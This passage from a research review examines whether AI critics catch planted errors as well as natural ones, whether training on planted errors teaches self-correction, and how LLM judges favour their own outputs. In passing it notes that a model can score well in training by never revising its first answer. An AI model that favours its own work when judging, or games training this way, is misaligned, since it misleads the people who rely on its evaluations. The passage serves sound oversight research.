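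Models had to point out the line that caused the failure. Among the ten models that took the full test, DeepSeek-V3 scored highest on programs with one error, at 48 percent, and Qwen2.5-72B on programs with several, at 21 percent. Models that reason at length took only a smaller sample of the test, where DeepSeek-R1 reached 49 percent on programs with one error and o1-mini reached 35 percent on programs with several. The researchers made the programs with several errors by combining single errors, so even the natural errors appeared in artificial combinations. The main results pool planted and natural errors, so they don't show which kind was easier to find. Every program contained an error, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

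### The same reviewers on both kinds of bug

The closest comparison comes from hardware design, where engineers describe a circuit in code before anyone builds it, and a model can review that code for bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) collects circuit code with natural bugs, mostly from attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder models to write the circuits. For 42 of the circuits, it also includes a version with a planted bug, made by a program that changed one operator in the correct code. Twelve models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed every version separately, without running any code.

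The natural and planted bugs were therefore in the same circuits, with the same specifications and correct versions for comparison. Together, the 12 reviewers gave 504 verdicts on each kind of bug.

| Kind of bug | Missed | Catch rate | Correct version rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 28 of 504 | 94.4% | 22% |
| Planted | 9 of 504 | 98.2% | 21% |

The reviewers missed natural bugs about three times as often as planted ones, and ten of the 12 models missed natural bugs more often. They rejected correct versions equally often in both conditions, so greater strictness alone doesn't explain why they caught more planted bugs. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out, while a model's own bug is surrounded by code that the model wrote to look right.

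This is good evidence that simple planted bugs are easier to catch, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Each reviewer saw only 42 bugs of each kind. In the full set of 114 circuits, Llama 3.3 70B accounted for about half of all missed bugs, and none of the other 11 models missed more than four, so one weak reviewer may have produced much of the gap. Mahmud reports a probability below 0.001 that the gap is due to chance, but the calculation pools 504 verdicts on only 42 circuits, and if several reviewers miss the same bug, those misses are not independent evidence.

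The gap could be larger with better generators. The Qwen2.5-Coder generators date from 2024, and most of the reviewers are newer and stronger. Zhou and colleagues found that errors by strong generators are harder to catch, while a program that swaps operators makes the same kind of bug no matter how good the generators are. The experiment also provides little evidence about carefully planted bugs like those in CriticGPT's training data, which could be harder to catch than natural ones.

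Kumar and colleagues report a far larger gap in ordinary software. Five models reviewed the 100 samples with rule-based bugs and 50 real pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that had fixed bugs in well-known projects. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the five, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. They conclude that tests using only planted bugs can overstate a model's ability by a factor of 12.

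The two sets differ greatly in length as well as in where the bugs came from. The planted samples had a median length of five lines, and the real ones 117. No planted sample was longer than 40 lines, so all 48 samples of more than 50 lines must be real. That leaves only two real samples of length comparable to the planted ones, too few to separate the effect of length from that of source.

The answer key for the real bugs is also doubtful. Kumar and colleagues generated it automatically, treating the lines that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. But they note that the fixes also contained reformatting and reorganised code, so the key probably lists many "bugs" that no reviewer should report. When they tested Haiku on 50 other real pull requests, for which people had listed the problems, its F1 score was 0.364, more than five times its score with the automatically generated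 key. So most of the apparent collapse may be due to the answer key, although the projects and the scoring method also differed.

Kumar and colleagues found that models ranked differently on planted and real bugs, so planted bugs that are too easy may also be unreliable for comparing models. Haiku came first on both kinds of bug, but Minimax M2.7 was second on planted bugs and last on real ones, while GPT-5.4 mini was last on planted bugs and third on real ones. The scores on real bugs were all so low that much of the ranking on them could be noise.

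### Older methods from software testing

Mahmud's single-operator changes come from mutation testing, in which engineers make slightly altered copies of a program, called mutants, and judge how thorough a set of tests is by the share of mutants it detects. Carefully selected mutants can indicate how well tests find real faults, which is a possible argument for using planted bugs to test critics too.

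But a test and a critic detect bugs in different ways. A test runs the program and compares its output with the expected output, so it doesn't matter whether the changed line looks odd. A critic reads the code, and if a function adds prices in four places and subtracts in a fifth, the critic may notice the inconsistency without knowing what the function is for. A mutant that is realistic enough for evaluating tests can therefore still be too easy for evaluating critics.

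Mutation testing also has a well-known problem: some mutations don't change how a program behaves. If a program multiplies a number by 1 and the mutant divides by 1, the two behave the same, so no test can tell them apart. A critic that accepts the mutant is right, but its score falls. Mahmud found a similar problem among his natural bugs. Six of his original 120 faulty circuits were equivalent to the correct ones and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of all the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed. Before he removed them, most models seemed to miss 30 to 50 percent of the bugs by one generator. Afterwards, nine of the 12 models missed none of that generator's remaining bugs. Natural errors can therefore be mislabeled too, and when reviewers miss few bugs, a few wrong labels can greatly distort the measured miss rate.

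Error seeding, which estimates how many natural bugs a review has left behind, also depends on planted bugs being as hard to find as natural ones:

estimated natural bugs = natural bugs found × (bugs planted / planted bugs found)

An estimate of how many bugs remain can be far off even if reviewers catch planted and natural bugs at similar rates. Suppose a set of circuits contains 1,000 natural bugs, and reviewers catch natural and planted bugs at the rates Mahmud measured. They find about 944 of the natural bugs, leaving 56. Using the catch rate for planted bugs, the team estimates that there were about 961 natural bugs in total, leaving only 17. The catch rates differ by less than four percentage points, but the estimate of remaining bugs is too low by a factor of three. A team that wants to know how many bugs a very good critic misses therefore needs a precise catch rate for natural bugs.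 Because such a critic misses so few, measuring that rate requires a large sample of natural bugs.

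## Whether training on planted errors carries over to natural ones

Planted errors can be useful for training a model even if they are misleading in a test. Training on them also shows how similar they are to natural errors. If the two are very similar, a model that learns to fix planted errors should get better at fixing natural ones.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* tried training on planted errors in two simple tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. The idea came partly from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on good driving may drift out of its lane and be unable to return, so developers shift the camera's position at random during training and teach the model to steer back.

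### Injecting a mistake into a multiplication

The researchers used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. For each task, they trained two versions of each model. They trained one only on correct worked solutions and the other on a set of worked solutions in which 20 percent contained one to four planted errors, each followed by a correction.

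Their example is 1234 × 5678. The correct solution multiplies 1234 by 8, 7, 6 and 5, which gives 9872, 8638, 7404 and 6170. It then adds these results, with the right number of zeros:

- 9872 + 86380 = 96252
- 96252 + 740400 = 836652
- 836652 + 6170000 = 7006652

In the first addition, the leftmost column is 8 plus a carried 1, which makes 9. A program changes this to 10, so the sum becomes 106252. Uncorrected, this error would make the final answer 7016652, which is 10,000 too high. But the training text continues with "Ah! I made a mistake", gives the correct sum and carries on. The researchers trained the model to predict the admission and the correction but not the wrong sum, so that it wouldn't learn to make the mistake.

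Half of the errors planted in additions were carrying mistakes. The others changed one or two digits or added a small random number. In Sudoku, half of the planted errors were invalid moves, and half filled a cell that could still have held another number. The researchers based the types of multiplication error on mistakes that trained models made.

### How the models handled natural errors

The researchers call a wrong step planted by their program a synthetic error. They call a natural one, written by the version trained only on correct solutions, an FT error (for "fine-tuned"). They cut each faulty solution off just after its first error and had the version trained on planted errors continue from there. They counted the error as recognised if the next step was the admission, and as corrected if the step after that was right.

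| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Even in multiplication, Qwen corrected only 40 percent of the natural errors, compared with 99 percent of the planted ones. When a model flagged a mistake but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step. Training on planted errors also did little to improve the accuracy of final answers. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

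The researchers tested whether the failure arose because the program didn't plant the kinds of mistakes the models really make. They took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and had the program produce 10,000 wrong versions of each step. In 95 to 99 percent of cases, at least one version matched the natural error exactly, so this doesn't explain the failure. Difficulty of checking doesn't explain it either, because a Sudoku move is much easier to check than to find.

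The problem may be where the planted errors were. The version of Qwen trained on correct solutions solved 92 percent of the multiplications. Each multiplication takes seven calculations, so if all seven were equally hard, Qwen would get nearly 99 percent of the calculations right. The program planted errors at random steps, so only about one in 85 would fall on a step that Qwen would get wrong. For the others, Qwen could work out the right result and compare it with the planted one. But its natural errors all fall on steps where its own working gives the wrong result, which is the situation the plausibility argument is about.

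This explanation fits Llama less well. Llama solved only 2 percent of the multiplications, so many planted errors must have been in steps that were hard for it. Yet it also recognised far fewer natural errors than planted ones.

The natural errors in this test came from the other version of the same model, so they weren't strictly the tested model's own. The final answers, which do depend on the tested model's own errors, improved very little.

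### Errors that change during training

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had found a similar mismatch with natural errors. They collected wrong answers that Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, gave to competition mathematics problems. They paired each with a correct answer to the same problem and trained the model to write the correct answer after the wrong one. The errors were the model's own when training began.

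As training went on, the model got better at correcting answers it had given before training, and slightly better even on new problems. But it got worse at correcting its current answers. Training had changed the model, so its mistakes were no longer the ones it had practised on.

Before training, a second attempt lowered Gemini's accuracy from 52.6 to 41.4 percent. After training, it raised accuracy from 52.4 to 54.2 percent. Most of this improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did so on 3.6 percent of the problems, down from 15.8. It corrected wrong answers on 5.4 percent, up slightly from 4.6. When the researchers added training examples in which both answers were right, the model no longer corrected any wrong answers or changed any right answers to wrong ones.

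Their remedy, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts that the model writes during training, so the errors stay current. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. The reward for the second answer is

reward = r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive constant, ideally greater than 1. If α is 2, a repaired answer earns 3, a right answer that stays right earns 1, and a spoiled answer costs 2. Without this bonus, a model can do well in training by giving its best answer first and never changing it. An earlier stage of training also discourages this, by improving the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written.

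After training with SCoRe, Gemini's accuracy rose from 60.0 percent on the first attempt to 64.4 percent on the second. It corrected 14.5 percent of its wrong first answers, up from just under 10 percent before training. Without the bonus, the gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.6, and without the earlier stage it fell to 2.2, so the method's success did not come only from using the model's current errors.

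### Keeping the errors current is not enough

More recent methods also collect errors during training. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) criticises correction data prepared in advance, because a model's errors change as it learns. Its method, for models that use software tools, simulates errors during training instead. In *MiRL* (2026), a checker examines each step a model takes in a task and flags those likely to lead to failure. A teacher model then writes a correction from the same point, and the task continues from the corrected step so that later errors can be found.

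A model's own errors can also be poor training data. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) examines training in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model supplies probabilities for each next word. If the student writes a wrong step, the teacher's next-word probabilities have to follow from that step, which may reinforce the mistake. In the experiment, the student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy on new problems fell.

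Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, avoided this problem in a small pilot by marking the errors first. They had GPT-5.6 Sol find a mistake in each wrong solution by two Qwen3 models and write an instruction for fixing it. A copy of the Qwen model, which also saw the correct solution, then wrote a correction starting at the error.

Training on these corrections made the models better at predicting similar corrections to new problems. But when they had to continue from an error themselves, they reached the right answer less often than models given the usual training. Training only on corrections also lowered accuracy on competition problems, by 7.3 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger. The pilot had only 25 test questions for one model and 20 for the other, and the untrained models were already right 86 to 92 percent of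 the time. The researchers collected the corrections in advance, so the pilot doesn't show what happens when the errors are updated during training.

### Critics and graders trained on planted errors

Planted errors have been more useful for training models to judge text. Tampered training data improved CriticGPT, and later studies have trained graders that check solutions step by step.

In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start with a logical argument that a program has verified. They corrupt one step and recalculate all the later steps from it. The program also checks that the corrupted step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The later steps are therefore consistent with the error, so no later contradiction reveals it.

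Training on 20,000 of these examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 score on natural mathematical errors from 4.1 to 19.2 percent. This is some evidence that the training carried over to another subject, but the score is still low, and part of the gain may come from learning what the task requires. The trained grader also got better at picking the best of eight answers to logic questions, with its average score rising from 52.8 to 59.1 percent. The original Llama model had written those answers, so training on planted errors helped the grader judge natural errors made by the model it was trained from.

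Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, set up a game between two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One copy turns a correct step into a wrong one, and the other, the critic, tries to detect the error. To check that the change does harm, a third model completes the solution several times from each version of the step. The error counts only if this model succeeds at least 75 percent of the time from the original step and never from the changed one.

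After two rounds, the critic's balanced accuracy had risen from 70.8 to 77.7 percent on ProcessBench, which contains natural errors, and from 54.9 to 60.5 percent on DeltaBench, which contains much longer reasoning. But its catch rate on DeltaBench fell from 64.0 to 52.8 percent, so the improvement there came entirely from accepting more correct steps.

The planted errors also had to be difficult enough for training on them to help. In one version of the second round, the copy planting errors fooled the critic only 13.2 percent of the time, and training on the results lowered the critic's balanced accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8 to 72.0 percent. The researchers got the final 77.7 percent by having that copy play against an earlier, weaker critic, which it fooled 32.5 percent of the time. Natural errors contributed too, because both copies had learned before the game began from mistakes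 that people had marked.

### FormalRx on planted and natural errors

A much larger set of planted errors comes from *FORMALRX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which covers translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A translation can be valid Lean but have the wrong meaning. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Wang, Huang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors of 28 types into correct translations. They kept 52,521 faulty translations that were valid Lean and had passed a second check of the error type.

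They used most of these, along with correct translations, to train three Qwen3 models to judge translations and to classify, locate and correct errors. They held back the rest for testing. They also tested the models' verdicts on two outside collections of natural errors, ConsistencyCheck and EPLA. The table shows balanced accuracy before and after training, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

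| Model size | Planted errors | ConsistencyCheck (natural) | EPLA (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 52% → 81% | 58% → 67% | 55% → 66% |
| 4 billion | 51% → 80% | 62% → 68% | 61% → 63% |
| 8 billion | 61% → 83% | 66% → 69% | 64% → 64% |

Training therefore helped with natural errors, but much less than with planted ones, and the benefit nearly disappeared for the largest model. Training mainly made that model reject fewer correct translations. The share it accepted rose from 34 to 82 percent, while the share of planted errors it caught fell from 87 to 84 percent.

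The planted test errors came from the same process as the training errors, which makes them an easy test. The natural collections also cover different problems, and some of EPLA's labels are doubtful, so the source of the errors may not explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues say the method needs more testing on natural errors before anyone can call it robust.

### Judging other work and repairing one's own

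Kumar and colleagues also tested program repair with Gemini 1.0 Pro. In one test, the model repaired incorrect programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. In the other, it wrote its own programs and then tried to improve them. The last column below is calculated from the published results.

| Training | Wrong programs by PaLM 2 repaired | Own wrong programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 17% |
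| Fixed pairs of wrong and right programs | 59.8% | 10% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 32% |

The columns use different programming problems, so results can be fairly compared only within a column. The two kinds of training look equally good on PaLM 2's errors. On the model's own errors, training on fixed pairs lowered the success rate of repairs, while SCoRe nearly doubled it. A developer who tested only on another model's errors would have missed this difference.

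A judge can learn general habits, such as checking whether each step follows from the last, that help even when its training errors differ from the ones it later judges. Chi and Wang's grader learned from symbolic logic and improved somewhat in mathematics. A model repairing its own work also has to produce a better step than its first one. The multiplication models often failed to do this, flagging a mistake and then repeating it.

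A model can also recover from an error without recognising it. When Qiu and Agarwal gave Qwen3 models the correct solution, the models recovered from a wrong step in 74.5 to 88.5 percent of attempts, depending on model size. In a separate test, also with the solution available, they identified only 13.0 to 25.5 percent of faulty passages as wrong. Some of these failures were replies without a readable verdict. The models could also have recovered in the first test by using the solution to solve the problem again. Training a model to recover from errors therefore may not make it better at judging them.

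Besides having a different role, the successful graders were mostly larger than the failed self-correctors. The planted errors also differed: those in SPC were selected to be harmful and difficult, while those in the multiplication experiment were random. To isolate the effect of role, researchers could train one copy of a model to judge and another to repair, using the same planted errors, and then test both on natural errors that this model and others make on the same questions.

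## Self-preference when a model compares or scores outputs

Besides checking whether an answer is right, judges are used to pick the better of two answers or to score each one, for instance when developers rank chatbots or choose training examples. If the judge wrote one of the answers, it may overrate that answer, which is called self-preference.

Self-preference is different from missing an error. Suppose a judge compares its own summary of a news article with another model's, and its own gives the wrong date. The judge may overlook the date, as it might have in the other summary. Or it may point out the wrong date and still rank its own summary first because of the wording. A judge that does neither can still pick its own answers most of the time, because a strong model often writes the better answer.

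Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show how to separate deserved votes from undeserved ones. Let A be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let m be how often the judge picks its own answer in those cases, and u how often it picks its own answer when the other one is better. Then

excess votes for itself = (1 − A) · u − A · (1 − m)

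If a judge's own answer is better in 80 percent of comparisons, and the judge picks it in 90 percent of those and 60 percent of the rest, it picks its own answer 84 percent of the time overall. That is only 4 points more than it should, because the 12 points from picking its own answer when it was worse are partly offset by the 8 points from failing to pick it when it was better. Several studies look only at cases where the judge's own answer is worse, because the overall rate doesn't show that the judge usually picks its own answer even then.

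### Recognition, predictability and repeated revision

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used news summaries to test whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B each summarised 1,000 articles from each of two collections, which already included summaries written by people. Each model then saw its own summary next to another one. In one prompt it had to pick the better summary, and in a separate prompt the one it had written. The ability to do the second task is called self-recognition.

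GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those written by the other two models and by people with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25 percent of the time and Llama 2 did so 89 percent of the time, so they averaged each model's confidence over both orders.

The study found signs of self-preference without using human ratings. If two models compare a summary written by one with a summary written by the other, and they agree, their confidence in their own summaries must add up to 100 percent. If GPT-4 is 70 percent confident that its own is better and GPT-3.5 is 60 percent confident that its own is, at least one is wrong. The sum was above 100 percent for every pair of models. This doesn't show which model is at fault, or whether it favours its own work or a style it also writes in.

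Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were over 90 percent accurate. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. This held even when the training and test articles came from different collections. Copies trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, showed the same relationship.

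The researchers did not claim to have proved that recognition causes self-preference. One reason for doubt is that the training rewarded a model for picking its own summary from a pair. The model may have kept picking its own when it was asked which summary was better instead of which one it wrote.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation of self-preference that doesn't require a model to recognize its own text. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for it, meaning that the model assigns a high probability to each successive word. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, cite this study as evidence that judges overrate likely text. This explanation extends the plausibility argument to good answers as well as bad ones, since a model would be most likely to approve of what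 it was most likely to write.

If this explanation is right, a judge should overrate any predictable text, no matter who wrote it. Later evidence only partly supports this. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity. Self-recognition and perplexity are hard to separate, however, because a model may recognise its text partly by how predictable it is.

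In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Xu, Zhu and colleagues studied models that repeatedly revise an answer using their own feedback, and reported that self-bias grows with revision. Suppose a model and an independent judge both give the first draft 6 out of 10. After three revisions, the model gives the answer 9 and the judge gives it 7, a gap of 2 points. Each revision follows the model's own preferences, so its scores can rise faster than the answer's quality.

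Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, object that this method assumes the model and the independent judge use the scale the same way. If the model gives 3 extra points for an improvement that the independent judge considers worth 1, the gap will grow even if the model would score anyone else's revisions the same way.

### Adjusting for the quality of the answers

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores to allow for quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama 3 and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The nine models then scored the answers too. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation:

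judge's score = judge's leniency + b · (human score) + self-bias + family bias

b measures how closely the judge follows the human scores. The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bias term only to answers by other models in its family. In one of the paper's illustrations, b is 0.8, self-bias is 0.25 and leniency is zero. If people score the judge's answer and an unrelated model's answer at 0.5 each, the judge scores its own at 0.65 and the other at 0.40.

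GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than predicted from human ratings, and also favoured other models in their families. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so even a small bias could change the models' ranking.

The adjustment depends on the human scores being a good measure of quality. The raters agreed only weakly after correcting for chance (0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because almost all the scores were high. If GPT-4o's answers are better in ways the raters missed, the equation counts the difference as bias.

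The equation also has no term for answers that every judge scores higher than people do. If all nine judges scored GPT-4o's answers above the human ratings, GPT-4o would appear to favour itself even if it scored its own answers just as the other judges did. Jin and colleagues included such a term when they estimated the own-error effect.

Questions with known answers make it possible to measure self-preference without human ratings. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where answers can be checked with an answer key or a program. It measured how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is objectively worse, and found that judges still tended to favour their own answers and that larger models did so more.

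The judge's answers don't deserve these votes, since it got every one of these questions wrong, but it may not be favouring itself. A judge that doesn't know how to solve a problem may have trouble choosing between any right answer and any wrong one.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Roytburg and colleagues devised a simple test of whether a judge favors an answer because it wrote it. Suppose a judge compares its own wrong answer with a correct one and picks its own 60 percent of the time. A researcher then replaces the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeps the correct answer. If the judge now picks the wrong answer 55 percent of the time, only 5 of the original 60 percentage points are due to the judge having written the answer. The other 55 reflect how badly it judges questions it can't answer.

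For each question, the researchers calculated

difference = (probability of choosing own wrong answer) − (probability of choosing another model's wrong answer)

They averaged this over all the questions the judge had got wrong, using the average for the other models' answers when several of them had also failed a question. They then tested whether the result was significantly above zero.

They repeated experiments from four earlier studies this way, including those by Panickssery's and Chen's groups, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 queries. Only 51 percent of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, the judges' general unreliability accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. The results below are a selection.

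| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing own worse answer | Left after subtracting other models' worse answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU (multiple choice) | 18.7% | −12.6 points | 210 |
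| Gemma 2 27B | Programming | 41.0% | +8.4 points | 65 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

The 89.6 percent reduction is measured from a baseline that counts every vote for the judge's own wrong answer as self-preference, including votes that would occur by chance. A judge that guessed at random would therefore start at 50 percent and end at zero, a reduction of 100 percent. The averages also include reductions of more than 100 percent, from judges that gave other models' wrong answers more credit than their own. In mathematics the average reduction was nearly 99 percent, yet Qwen2.5-72B still gave its own wrong answers 20 points more than other models' wrong answers.

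The correction mainly changes which judges seem to prefer their own outputs. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate before the correction, 49 percent, and the second lowest after it, 3.2 percent. The Qwen2.5 models still showed some self-preference on several tasks after the correction, and 7 of 11 judges still showed a significant amount on MMLU. The samples for the strongest models are small because these models get few questions wrong.

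The correction weakens the result of the original summary experiment most. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each gave their own inferior summaries a probability of 47 to 50 percent, but gave other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more. This casts doubt on the idea that the two models favoured their own summaries because they recognised them. But the comparison is less exact for summaries than for sums. A newer model, GPT-5.2, decided which summaries were inferior, and two summaries that both lose to a third may lose by very different margins.

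Any remaining difference could come from the own-error effect, since whatever led a judge to write a wrong answer may also make that answer convincing to it. Roytburg and colleagues partly tested this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise. The reasoning or wording that led to the final answer might therefore explain the remaining difference, but the answer itself doesn't.

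### Comparing answers of equal quality

A fair judge should not favour its own answer over an equally good one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of equally good answers among the responses of 20 models to 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points.

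Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. A vote for itself counted only if it picked its own answer both times. The researchers compared this rate with a baseline from pairs of other models' answers:

self-preference = (rate of picking own answer both times) − (rate of picking a given other model's answer both times)

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1 percent of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer both times in 19.3 percent of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2 percent. In all, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference.

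Models that were capable judges could still be biased for or against their own answers. Thirteen of the models picked the better answer at least 80 percent of the time when the quality gap was large. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and only three fell in between.

The baseline can't also remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. When a judge compares two other models' answers, either can be the "given" one, so the baseline is half the share of these pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. LongCat's baseline of 43.4 percent means it was consistent in about 87 percent of these pairs. A judge that always picks the longer answer would also be consistent, and if it wrote the longest answers, it would seem to favour itself. Having other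 judges assess the pairs that include LongCat's answers would show whether they also preferred those answers.

The pairs may also be less equal than they seem. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the permitted gap. Human experts checked deliberately difficult pairs and agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal 79.8 percent of the time.

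### Judging one requirement at a time

Many recent tests use a rubric, a list of requirements that an answer either meets or does not, such as "contains no commas". A judge has less room for taste when it only has to answer yes or no to each item. Pombal and colleagues tested whether this removes self-preference, using 12 models as both generators and judges. For two of their three tests, a program could check every item: instructions about the form of an answer, and whether a piece of code would pass a particular test. They measured

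self-preference ratio = (false acceptance rate for own output) / (average false acceptance rate for unrelated models' output)

A ratio of 1 means the judge treats its own failures like those of unrelated models. The third test used medical conversations, where many items are matters of opinion. For this test, the researchers used the majority verdict of five large models as the reference.

| Judge | Instructions | Code | Medical conversations |
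|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

For instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. The code results were much more striking, especially GPT-5's ratio of 20. Even so, GPT-5 judged 97 percent of all the items correctly. A judge that wrongly accepts 0.5 percent of other models' failures and 10 percent of its own would have a ratio of 20 while still catching 90 percent of its own failures.

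GPT-5's failures might be harder to detect than those of weaker models. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often the 12 judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest, so difficulty explains only part of the effect.

But, as in VeriMap, the other models' failures include many on problems that GPT-5 can solve. The ratio may therefore be due more to the own-error effect than to GPT-5 favouring its own work. Replacing GPT-5's failed programs with other models' failed programs for the same problems would help separate the two effects.

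In the medical test, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more out of 100 than the reference did, after allowing for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points more. A difference of a few points could change the order of the leading models. Self-preference was stronger for items about communication or emergency referrals than for items about accuracy. It was also stronger for items that describe a fault, where the answer loses points if the judge says yes. Every model family had a member on the reference panel, so the true bias may be somewhat larger.

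On the instruction test, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they assessed each answer separately, whether item by item or with one overall score. Judges saw the same list of requirements in every format. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when another is beside it.

### Judges that look at images

In a study by Koyama and colleagues, twelve models that read both images and text wrote captions for 4,500 photographs. The models then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without.

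The researchers arranged the average scores in a grid by judge and generator. They first put all the judges on the same scale, so that a generous judge no longer stood out. They then compared each judge's score for a generator with the average for that generator, which removes differences in caption quality. An adjusted score of 1 means that a judge rated a model's captions one standard deviation higher than the judges did on average.

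All 12 models had positive scores for their own captions, with and without the reference captions. If the scores were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,000 times. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest score with the reference captions, 3.02. The highest possible with 12 judges is about 3.3, so its ratings of its own captions were quite different from the other judges' ratings. GPT-4o scored only 0.55. These scores don't show how many points a model added to its own captions, because a small difference can produce a high score when the other judges closely agree.

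In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook pieces of wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. It gave this caption a perfect score, while most other judges scored it below their average. Gemini may have favoured its own caption, or it may have made the same mistake when it processed the photograph again.

Some models also favoured models related to them. LLaVA-1.5 gave relatively high scores to two later LLaVA models, which reuse parts of its training process or data. Models built on Qwen tended to favour one another.

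### Remedies and what they leave

Rewriting an answer before the judge sees it should make its author harder to recognise. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this on answers to reading comprehension questions, by replacing words with synonyms and by paraphrasing. Rewriting removes clues in the wording but leaves the claims and reasoning, which the judge may accept because it would have produced them too. Rewriting can also change the quality of the answer.

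In this setup, the three judges gave their own wrong answers a probability of between 30 and 35 percent. After Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction, Llama 4 Scout still had 6.5 points of self-preference, and the other two judges favoured other models' wrong answers. A fall in votes for a judge's own wrong answers is therefore not enough to show that hiding the author worked. The researcher also has to rewrite other models' wrong answers and check whether votes for those fall just as much.

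Asking the judge to reason before deciding might help it find the better answer, but the effect on self-preference is inconsistent. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that reasoning reduced self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, using the replaced answers as a baseline, found that self-preference fell in some cases and rose in others, particularly for Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reduce it on the instruction test.

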